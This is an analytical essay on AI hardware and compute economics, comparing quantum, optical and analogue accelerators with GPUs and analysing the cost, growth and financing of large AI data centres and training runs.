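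DARPA considers it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033. Micah Stoutimore, its managing director for the programme, said in October that the agency would "increasingly expect" this, according to *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agency reasons that the companies face different obstacles, so one company's failure is only weak evidence that the others will fail. If the six companies' chances were independent, each would need only an 11% chance of success to make at least one success slightly more likely than not.

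However, better classical algorithms would lower the value of all the companies' machines at once, as the classical calculation for FeMoco, which needed little computing, may already have done. DARPA's definition also doesn't consider whether a classical computer could produce the same answers for less, as a buyer would. If it could, the quantum computer would be a bad purchase even if its answers were worth more than it cost.

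### Training neural networks

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying dense matrices, which are large tables of numbers with few zeros. An H100 at 40% utilisation does as much arithmetic in one second as Hoefler, Häner and Troyer's future quantum computer would do in about 600 years, so the quantum computer could compete only if someone found a much better algorithm for it.

In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) surveyed the candidate algorithms and estimated *C* at 10¹³ relative to GPUs. A factor of 10³ comes from slower operations, 10² from error correction, and 10⁸ from the greater number of parallel operations GPUs provide per dollar. The table applies that ratio to three common tasks, ignoring the constants and precision terms in the formulas. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token in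 a text to the others, and its quantum version works only if most of those relations are negligible.

| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size | Size in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices | *N*³ | *N*² | 10¹³ | About 16,000 in a large model |
| Attention over *N* tokens | *N*² | *N*^1.5 | 10²⁶ | About 10¹³ in an entire training set |
| Searching *N* possible training settings | *N* | √*N* | 10²⁶ | Several hundred |

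Moving data would be another obstacle. A model with 405 billion weights of 16 bits each contains about 6.5 trillion bits. The future quantum computer would take 1.8 hours to load them, compared with a quarter of a second at the speed of an H100's memory. Training changes the weights repeatedly, and if the quantum computer had to reload them for a million updates, loading alone would take about 200 years.

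The best counterargument is that some quantum algorithms have exponential speedups, which could overcome even a ratio of 10¹³. The Harrow–Hassidim–Lloyd algorithm solves certain systems of linear equations exponentially faster, and researchers have proposed using it to train networks or group training data. For a task that takes *n* classical steps and log *n* quantum steps, the break-even size is about 3 × 10¹⁴ items. That is roughly 30 times larger than the largest language datasets in 2025, but those datasets were more than doubling every year, so they could reach it around 2030.

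Such algorithms need data that has the right mathematical structure and is already in QRAM, which may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or impossible. They also produce their answers as amplitudes, so reading out every weight of a trained network would use up most of the time saved. One proposal avoids this by returning only the trained network's predictions, but it can't supply weights to run on ordinary chips. A quantum algorithm for recommending products seemed exponentially faster than classical ones until Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that did nearly as well.

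Supporters can also reply that researchers discovered much of modern AI by experiment, without first proving that it would work. Once large quantum computers exist, researchers could try new kinds of network on them and might find speedups that nobody predicted. A network made of qubits could also hold a lot of information, because *n* qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes. The evidence so far is discouraging. Gundlach and colleagues cite benchmarks in which quantum neural networks did no better than classical ones, and quantum networks can be hard to train because the signals that guide training become too weak to use.

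The case for quantum computers is stronger when the data come from quantum experiments. Huang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a quantum computer can learn some properties of quantum systems from exponentially fewer experiments than a classical one needs. That could be valuable in physics and chemistry, but there is no sign yet that it would help with language or images, which make up most of what AI companies train on. To help with those, a quantum computer would need an algorithm with a far larger speedup than Grover's, and a way to use it without loading and unloading all the data.

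## Chips that compute with light or analogue signals

An analogue chip represents numbers as physical quantities, such as the brightness of a beam or the strength of a current, and uses physics to do the arithmetic. Such chips suit neural networks because the networks tolerate small errors and spend most of their time multiplying a matrix of stored numbers (weights) by a list of inputs (a vector).

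Optical and analogue chips can multiply numbers using almost no energy. Converting the numbers between digital and analogue form takes much more, and so does fetching the weights from memory. Partly for this reason, the best-known optical processor is less efficient than an H100. Optical links, which only carry data between ordinary chips, have sold much better.

### Multiplying in one pass

To multiply an *n* × *n* matrix by a vector, a digital chip multiplies each weight in a row by the matching input, adds up the products, and repeats this for each remaining row. That takes *n*² multiplications and about as many additions.

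An optical array can do all the multiplications at once. The brightness of each of *n* beams represents one input. Each beam spreads across a column of *n* cells, and each cell lets through a share of the light equal to its weight. A detector for each row collects the light from that row's cells, which adds up the products. For example, if two beams have brightness 0.8 and 0.5 and their cells in one row let through 50% and 20%, that row's detector receives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. To allow for negative weights, the chip subtracts the reading of a second detector.

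Electronic analogue arrays work similarly. Each input is a voltage, each weight is the conductance of a memory cell, and the current through the cell is their product. The currents add up where the cells share a wire.

A digital multiplier uses energy each time it charges its wires, but light can pass through an optical array with very little loss. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, gives the extreme example of white paint, which multiplies a vector by a random matrix with more than a million rows and columns when it scatters light. *Integrated photonic computing* (2026) describes a design that uses 10⁻¹⁹ joules for a multiplication and an addition, less than the energy of one photon. An H100 at its 8-bit peak uses about seven million times as much, although the H100's figure covers the whole chip.

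Optics is promising mainly because many beams can work in parallel without producing much heat. The speed of light matters little. McMahon points out that signals already cross a chip's wires at about a fifth of the speed of light in a vacuum, and that light in a silicon channel is only about twice as fast as those signals.

### The cost of conversion

An *n* × *n* array needs *n* converters to turn digital inputs into analogue signals and *n* more to turn the results back. If each input costs *E*_in and each output *E*_out, the conversion energy per operation is

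*n*(*E*_in + *E*_out) ÷ 2*n*² = (*E*_in + *E*_out) ÷ 2*n*

so doubling the width of the array halves the overhead per operation.

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) collects typical figures for the parts. The table uses its values for 10 billion samples per second. An 8-bit converter has 256 levels, and engineers quote its energy use per level, also called a conversion step.

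| Part | Published figure | Energy per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-to-analogue converter | 16 femtojoules per step | 4.1 picojoules |
| Amplifier behind the detector | 30 milliwatts | 3.0 picojoules |
| Analogue-to-digital converter | 50 femtojoules per step | 12.8 picojoules |
| Total | | 19.9 picojoules |

Conversion therefore uses about 10/*n* picojoules per operation, or 1.2 picojoules for an array 8 cells wide and 0.16 for one 64 cells wide. The H100 uses 0.35 picojoules per 8-bit operation at its peak, so the array matches it at a width of about 28 cells. This comparison favours the array, because the H100's figure includes its memory and the rest of the card.

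Higher precision takes more energy. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels, so at 10 bits the total would rise to about 71 picojoules. McMahon thinks it is difficult for any analogue computer to exceed about 10 bits of effective precision. Ten bits is enough to run many trained networks, but training them usually requires more.

### Why the array can't grow indefinitely

As an array gets wider, each beam has to supply more cells, so each detector receives a smaller share of it. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that the signal must be 50 times as strong as the amplifier's noise to match a digital system with 4-bit weights. They compared three designs:

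- **Ring resonators**, which filter light by wavelength, need laser power that grows as *n*^1.5. Laser energy per operation therefore falls as 1/√*n*. But each input needs its own band of wavelengths, and at 10 billion samples per second the usual telecommunications band has room for only about 40. Slower signals would leave room for more inputs, but each sample would then use more amplifier energy.
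- **Crossbars**, which split and recombine beams, need laser power that grows as *n*^2.5. The laser energy per operation rises as √*n*, which eventually outweighs the saving on conversion.
- **Interferometer meshes** send light through as many as *n* + 1 adjustable splitters in a row. If each splitter loses 5% of the light, less than 1% gets through a mesh 100 wide.

Holding the weights in place can also use power. Some meshes set each weight with a 25-milliwatt heater, which adds 1.25 picojoules per operation at 10 billion samples per second. This figure is the same for any array width, because the number of heaters and the number of operations both grow as *n*². Materials that keep their setting without power would avoid this energy use, but they are less mature.

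The weights also have to come from somewhere. Light has no natural way of holding data, so *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) keeps them in electronic memory and identifies reading them as a dominant bottleneck. An array 128 cells wide holds only 16,384 weights, so a large model would have to pass through it in pieces. Reading an 8-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes about 32 picojoules. If the array uses each weight for *b* different inputs before replacing it, conversion and memory together cost about

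10/*n* + 16/*b* picojoules per operation

With *n* at 128 and one input, memory takes 16 picojoules and conversion takes 0.08. With 256 inputs, the total falls to 0.14 picojoules. A GPU has to read the same weights from memory, so optical arithmetic saves almost nothing when a model answers one user at a time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a compatible result from Anderson and colleagues, who found that optical versions of language models saved energy mainly when the models and batches were large.

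### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the total gain from speeding up only part of a job. If that part takes a share *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share of the job sped up | Part is 10 times as fast | Part is 100 times as fast | Part takes no time |
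|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |

The same formula applies to energy and money. *A New Kind of Computer*, by Lightmatter, an American company that built an optical processor, acknowledges that moving data in AI work takes at least as much time and energy as the computation. If so, arithmetic that took no time or energy would at most double overall speed or efficiency. In simulations of language models, *LightCode* (2025) found that moving work to optical hardware saved a lot of energy but no time. It attributes the lack of speedup to memory that could not supply data fast enough.

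The financial gain is smaller still, because electricity is under 7% of an H100's hourly cost. To cut costs substantially, an analogue chip would have to compute faster or be cheaper to build, as well as use less energy.

### Lightmatter's processor and PACE

Lightmatter described its processor in *Nature* in April 2025. The processor has four optical cores, each 128 cells wide, and runs standard networks for recognising images, processing language and playing Atari games. On one image test, a network running on it without retraining reached 97.8% of the accuracy achieved with 32-bit digital arithmetic. The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second using a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale factor.

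Lightmatter's processor draws 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, so it performs about 0.82 trillion operations per second per watt. The H100 reaches 1.4 trillion per watt at 16 bits and performs 15 times as many operations per second in total. The Lightmatter processor's speed implies that each core does only about 500 million matrix-vector multiplications per second, so its clock is slower than a GPU's.

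Lightmatter gives no price. If an H100 costs $26,000, Lightmatter's processor, which has a fifteenth of the speed, would have to cost about $1,700 to offer the same peak computation per dollar. Its package contains six chips, with 50 billion transistors and a million optical components that each need active control to stay stable. The electronics around the optical cores therefore use more than half as many transistors as an H100, which has about 80 billion, for a processor with 7% of the H100's speed. However, Lightmatter can make these electronics on an older and cheaper process.

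Lightelligence's PACE appeared in *Nature* at the same time. Its array is 64 cells wide and completes a multiplication in 3 nanoseconds with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), written by Lightelligence employees, reports that PACE solved certain optimisation problems about a hundred times as fast as commercial GPUs. This compares the time taken per problem, and these problems consist of many small sequential steps, which leave most of a GPU idle. If PACE started a new multiplication every 3 nanoseconds, it would do 2.7 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of an H100's rate.

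### Microsoft's analogue optical computer

Microsoft tried to avoid most of the conversions between analogue and digital form. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a machine that passes signals around a loop. Sixteen tiny lamps send light through a screen whose pixels hold the weights, and analogue circuits process the detected light and drive the lamps again. Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine repeats this until the signals stop changing and only then converts the result to digital form.

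Microsoft's prototype holds 256 weights, or up to 4,096 if it works through a model in sections. It classified small images of digits and clothing, and it found the best solution to a 41-variable problem in settling financial transactions. The image test illustrates Amdahl's law. For each image, a digital computer did a total of about 12,700 multiplications before and after the optical stage, which did about 2,300 over nine passes. If every multiplication would otherwise take equally long, even an infinitely fast optical stage would make the whole calculation only about 1.2 times as fast. Microsoft is targeting models that spend far more of their time in the optical stage.

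Microsoft projects 500 trillion operations per second per watt at 8 bits, compared with up to 4.5 trillion for GPUs. That figure is for a future machine with 100 million weights that performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 16 million times what the prototype does at 20 nanoseconds per pass. Its lamps would also have to switch several times faster than the prototype's. In the projected power budget of 806 watts, Kalinin and colleagues allot about 1 watt to converters, 147 to the lamps and 660 to the amplifiers behind the detectors. The loop removes nearly all the power needed for digital conversion, but turning light back into electrical signals still takes most of the total.

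### Newer systems, and an electronic rival

The optical systems of 2026 are not obviously closer to competing with GPUs. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was fitted into a standard server rack and connected to PyTorch, a common AI programming tool. It has nine inputs and three outputs, and with the converters in the worked example, an array that small would use about 1.6 picojoules per operation on conversion alone, more than four times the H100's total energy per operation.

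*LightMat-HP* (2026) reports that its system's efficiency rose from 1.23 billion operations per second per watt for matrices 16 wide to 39 billion for matrices 1,024 wide, because larger jobs spread the fixed power use of the lasers, converters and control circuits over more operations. An H100's peak 16-bit efficiency is about 36 times the higher of these figures.

IBM's Hermes, an electronic analogue chip, does better. It stores weights in a material that changes between two solid states, and reaches 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt with 8-bit inputs, about 3.4 times the H100's peak. It keeps all its weights in its arrays, so it doesn't have to fetch them, but the arrays hold only 4.2 million. A language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, would need about 1,700 of these chips.

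| System | Trillion operations per second per watt | What its makers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 0.82 (16-bit) | Accuracy, speed and power |
| PACE | Not the main claim | Time to solve a problem |
| Microsoft | 500 (8-bit, projected) | Energy per operation |
| *LightMat-HP* | 0.039 | Energy, speed and delay |
| IBM Hermes | 9.76 (8-bit inputs) | Energy and speed |
| H100, for reference | 1.4 (16-bit), 2.8 (8-bit) | |

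*What is next for LLMs?* is much more favourable, concluding that the most advanced optical systems already beat electronic ones by orders of magnitude in energy efficiency and in computation per unit of chip area. But its figure for an NVIDIA GPU is only 0.63 trillion operations per joule, less than a quarter of the H100's 8-bit peak. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues also warn that many estimates for optical chips assume ideal connections to the electronics. Once they included the electronics, their most efficient optical design had an upper limit of about 15 trillion operations per joule.

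### Mythic and the market for analogue chips

Mythic, an American start-up, sold an analogue chip that stored weights as electric charge in flash memory. It was meant for cameras, drones and other devices with limited power. The company raised about $160 million but ran out of money in November 2022, before its chips sold in large numbers. Investors revived it with $13 million in 2023 and put in another $125 million in December 2025.

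Mythic needed to sell a very large number of chips, because recovering $160 million from sales of 100,000 would add $1,600 to the price of each, more than most cameras cost. Google could use its TPU in its own data centres, but Mythic had to persuade many manufacturers to design products around an unfamiliar chip.

Software makes that harder because, as Liu and colleagues explain, existing AI programs, number formats and training methods are built for digital hardware. Developers may therefore have to retrain a model to tolerate an analogue chip's noise. Mythic now seems to be pairing its technology with conventional circuits. Harold (2026) reports in *Mythic and Videantis* that the company is working with Videantis, a designer of digital processors, to combine analogue and digital computing. Mythic also advertises to carmakers, robot makers, the military and companies that run language models.

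### Thermodynamic chips

Extropic, another American start-up, makes "thermodynamic" chips, which use the natural electrical noise in transistors to produce random bits with adjustable probabilities. Some AI models generate images by drawing many random samples, which a GPU has to calculate with ordinary arithmetic. In October 2025 Extropic claimed that its approach could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. It had built small prototype chips and a test board, but that figure came from a simulation of a larger chip generating tiny images of clothing. The company had not shown a comparable saving on a large language model or a complete computer.

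### Optical links between ordinary chips

Data centres already commonly use light to carry data. An electrical signal at 10 gigahertz fades about 10,000 times faster per metre than an optical one, according to McMahon, so over long distances it is worth converting the signal to light and back. A commercial transceiver that carries 400 billion bits per second draws roughly 10 watts, or 25 picojoules per bit. That is too much energy for a connection between neighbouring circuits but reasonable for one between distant servers.

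Some switches redirect light without converting it to an electrical signal. Google uses switches in which tiny mirrors steer beams between 136 ports. PsiQuantum, a company in DARPA's quantum programme, has adapted its technology to make an on-chip optical switch that loses less light than its rivals, though the laboratory version has only eight ports. Downing (2026) reports in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* that larger versions are in development.

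Optical links can also give chips access to more memory. Ding and Diep (2025), in *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators*, describe a system from their employer, Celestial AI, that offers up to 32 trillion bytes of shared memory, as much as 400 H100s have. Its switch moves 115 trillion bits per second, about the memory bandwidth of four H100s, so the system adds far more memory capacity than bandwidth. The design doesn't require significant changes to the GPU's processing cores.

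Lightmatter has moved toward optical links between chips. It calls its optical processor a look ahead and says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. By 2024 it had raised $850 million and reached a valuation of $4.4 billion, and in 2025 it demonstrated four racks of production hardware for its links, according to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*. Ayar Labs, which also makes optical links, has backing from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

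Optical links are easier to sell because customers can keep their GPUs and most of their software. They could also raise utilisation, which is worth more to a buyer than saving electricity. In the worked example, the network costs about $9,800 per H100. If a better network let each chip do 10% more useful work, the buyer could pay about $5,800 more per chip for that network over five years and still break even.

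## The largest AI data centres and who pays for them

Each operation on an AI chip costs less every year, but developers run so many more that their total bill keeps rising. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026. Cheaper hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in the computation used to train leading AI models, and larger budgets account for most of the rest.

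Three of the four companies already spend more cash than they take in. If spending levelled off, training computation would eventually grow by about 49% a year instead of fivefold. At some sites electricity is harder to get than money, so an efficient chip can be worth far more than the cost of the electricity it saves.

### How fast the largest machines have grown

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gathered data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They estimated growth rates from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The fastest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

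| | Growth per year, 2019–2025 | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend continued to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing rate at 16 bits | 2.5 times | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0 times | 300 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |

Performance grew faster than cost, so each dollar of hardware bought about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before (2.5 ÷ 1.9). Pilz and colleagues thought that chip production and investment could probably keep up until 2030. They were less sure about the electricity supply, because 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no industrial site uses that much. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, so they may have missed some large systems.

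The largest sites have since grown faster than this trend. By November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis had as much computing power as 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. That is about 7.5 times what Colossus had 20 months earlier, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year would have given 4.6 times. Epoch AI found in June that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a slower doubling time for electrical power of ten months, or 2.3 times a year.

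Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028. If the record for the largest AI data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 6 million by then. Either growth will slow or some company will build a larger site than any now on Epoch AI's list.

Estimates of what such a site costs differ by a factor of two. S&P Global (2026) gives $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, at September 2025 prices. Epoch AI's cost model gives $38 billion, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts for its computers in November, so at $38 billion per gigawatt it would have cost $36 billion. If about two-thirds of that was for hardware, the hardware cost $23 billion. Colossus's hardware cost $7 billion, which would have grown to $20 billion by then at the old trend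 of 1.9 times a year. On these rough figures, hardware cost has stayed close to its old trend while performance has risen above trend, which fits the jump in computation per dollar that came with Blackwell chips.

### What a training run costs

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023. Starting from their estimate of $40 million for GPT-4, they expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI now puts the growth at a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, the cost would rise from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 to about $4.7 billion by the start of 2027. Both figures are estimates, because developers rarely publish their costs.

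The two growth rates are closer than they look. Cottier and colleagues' confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 2.9, and their estimate rises to about 3 when they exclude models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs they had to guess. As a check, they priced the same kind of training runs at cloud rental rates, which roughly doubled the costs but gave almost the same growth, 2.5 times a year.

These figures cover only the final training run. Experiments and failed attempts bring the total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost, including their shares in the company, and computing hardware accounted for 47–64%. Halving the price of hardware would therefore have cut the cost of developing those models by a quarter to a third.

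### Where the growth in computation comes from

The computation in a training run is a product of four things:

hardware budget × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × running time

Their growth rates multiply too. Since 2020, the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5 times a year. Chips improved by a factor of 1.49 a year in computation per dollar, which leaves

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

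for larger budgets and longer runs. That is close to Epoch AI's separate figure of 3.5 for the growth in training cost. Cottier and colleagues cite an estimate that training times were growing 1.2 times a year. If they still are, the amount spent on hardware for each run has been growing about 2.8 times a year. The last column below gives each factor's share on a logarithmic scale, where two doublings count for twice as much as one.

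| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.2 | 11% |
| More money for hardware | 2.8 | 64% |

The division is approximate because the 1.49 is for 2023 to 2025, while the 5 is for the years since 2020. The result also includes one-time gains from using shorter numbers, which are not extra spending.

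The next table shows what would happen if spending on training grew more slowly while chips kept improving at 49% a year. The middle rows assume that training spending grows as fast as the largest technology companies' capital spending (70% a year) or the cash their businesses bring in (23% a year).

| Growth in spending | Growth in computation per year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
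|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times a year, as since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 years | 3,100 times |
| 70% a year | 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 100 times |
| 23% a year | 1.8 times | 3.8 years | 21 times |
| None | 1.5 times | 5.8 years | 7 times |

The slowdown would be gradual because old chips keep running. Suppose companies had been raising their spending by 70% a year and then held it constant. If they scrapped no chips, their total computing power would still grow by a factor of 1.9 in the first year and 1.7 in the second. The annual growth factor would then fall towards 1.49.

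A developer could also take a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than the leading developers' models, so that share could grow, but not for long. Training computation has been growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of chips sold has grown only 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share doubles every year. At these rates, if the largest run used 1% of the supply, the largest run six years later would need 64%.

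### Capital spending and revenue in 2026

The four largest spenders spent more than $210 billion on capital investment between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table compares this with the revenue it is meant to support. Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026) published their own revenue figures. The other revenue figures come from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) and *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026).

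| Company | Capital spending, July–September | Plan for 2026 | Revenue, July–September | Revenue growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | Cloud (AWS): $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Cloud: $31 billion | About 100% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | Cloud (Azure): $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Whole company: $64.6 billion | 26% |

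Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's total, and the company's plan for the year also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Cloud revenue also includes ordinary storage and web hosting.

AI developers' own revenue has grown even faster. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (their latest revenue scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July. Anthropic's alone rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. Adding this money to the cloud companies' revenue would count much of it twice, because the developers pay much of it to those companies to rent chips. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according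 to Epoch AI, but in February its annualised revenue had only just passed half that.

### The case that spending must slow

A company can pay for data centres out of its operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before any investment. Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow at Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. From spring 2023 to early 2026, capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. A year later, the companies would have to fund 28% of their capital spending from other sources (1 − 1.23 ÷ 1.70), and a year after that, 48%.

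Epoch AI's trends implied that spending would exceed incoming cash in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of that year at Meta. Fitzgerald reports that both companies, along with Amazon, already spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a European fine and to stocking up on TPUs for sale. Amazon's is harder to explain away, since it totalled $42.4 billion over a full year. Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 40% to 20% in a year.

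The size of the economy also limits how much can be spent on data centres. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks made up 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. If this investment grew 70% a year while GDP grew 5%, it would pass 10% of GDP in about four years.

*AI Capex Arms Race*, an essay written from a lender's point of view, compares the whole build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company and rely on its earnings to repay the debt. It considers what would happen if the cost of running AI models fell a hundredfold before the companies had written off their hardware. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a related problem for developers, who have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Each new customer also adds to their computing bill.

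### The case that revenue justifies it

Capital spending pays for several years of use, so comparing it with one year's revenue makes it look worse than it is. Amazon, Google and Microsoft plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. Google says that 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networks and 35% on data centres. Suppose the same split holds for all three. Each dollar of servers costs about 24 cents a year with interest if it lasts five years, and each dollar of buildings about 9 cents if the owner pays it off over 20 years at 6%. The yearly cost is then

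0.65 × $590 billion × 0.24 + 0.35 × $590 billion × 0.09 ≈ $111 billion

Electricity adds about $11 billion, for a total of $122 billion. Over the past year, the three companies' quarterly cloud revenue grew by about $39 billion, or $157 billion at an annual rate. If it grows by that much again when the new hardware comes into use, the increase will cover the $122 billion, with some left for staff and software.

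The result depends heavily on how long the chips generate revenue. If they were worth nothing after three years, each dollar of servers would cost about 37 cents a year and the total would rise to $173 billion, more than the extra revenue. Google writes off its servers over six years. Microsoft faces the same risk, because about three-quarters of its capital spending goes on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, according to Yicai's report on Microsoft's October results.

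Revenue from AI services can grow even as prices fall. Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs AI models for other companies, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, and the largest American companies spent nearly 7 times as much on it. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that use grew much faster than prices fell. But if prices fell a hundredfold, use would have to rise a hundredfold to keep revenue level.

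Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He has an incentive to sound confident, but AWS's operating income did rise from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year. His case is weaker because some of the cloud companies' new revenue comes from AI developers who are spending investors' money, and that revenue would shrink if the investors stopped funding them.

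Spending has so far not levelled off, although some people expected it to. Analysts' average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies.

### Borrowing against future revenue

Companies that run short of cash can borrow or sell shares. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). AI developers have shorter track records and less to offer as security, so their borrowing is a better test of how much risk lenders will accept.

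Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which benefits from TPU sales, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The main part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee is repaid last and pays 8.5%.

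The higher rate adds little to the cost of computing. Repaying a dollar in equal payments over five years costs 23.6 cents a year at 5.75% and 25.4 cents at 8.5%, about 8% more. Repaying it over three years at the lower rate costs 37.2 cents a year, 58% more than over five. So the useful life of the chips matters much more to the borrower than the interest rate does.

It also matters to lenders, because the machines are their security. If new chips offer 49% more computation per dollar each year, and used machines lose value at the same pace, a machine would be worth 45% of its purchase price after two years, while the borrower would still owe 63% on the five-year loan. Lenders would lose money by seizing and selling the machines, which helps explain why they wanted Broadcom's guarantee. In 2026 a chip shortage kept used machines worth more than this, but a fall in demand would lower their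 price just when borrowers were most likely to default.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest developers. But The Information reports the view that capital is now the main bottleneck, in an article on a discussion among executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller companies rent out chips and lack Google's cash flow, so both views may be right about different borrowers. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would take almost $700 billion, far more than lenders have put into such arrangements so far.

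### Scarce power makes efficient chips more valuable

Companies that can pay for a data centre can't always get a grid connection. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and AI facilities to account for about three-quarters of the increase. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on growth (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, and the agency expects that some will never open. The 9-gigawatt machine in Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation would alone use about a fifth of the increase the IEA projects for AI.

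At a site with a fixed power supply, revenue depends on how much computation each megawatt produces, which varies widely between sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2. But in June Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to have about 820,000 H100-equivalents until 2028. If that is still right, Colossus 2 gets about twice as much computation from each megawatt as New Carlisle does.

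Take a site with 100 megawatts. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts at full load, counting its share of the server, network and cooling, so the site can run about 72,000 of them. A new chip that did the same work on half the power would let the owner run 144,000. If the new chip does *f* times as much work per watt, the most the owner should pay for it, above the price of an H100 system, is

(1 − 1/*f*) × (*R* − *c* − *u*)

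per hour of use, where *R* is the rent, *c* the hourly cost of the H100 system and *u* its upkeep. The table uses the worked example's values, 119.7 cents for *c* and 4.3 cents for *u*, and an *f* of 2. It leaves out interest.

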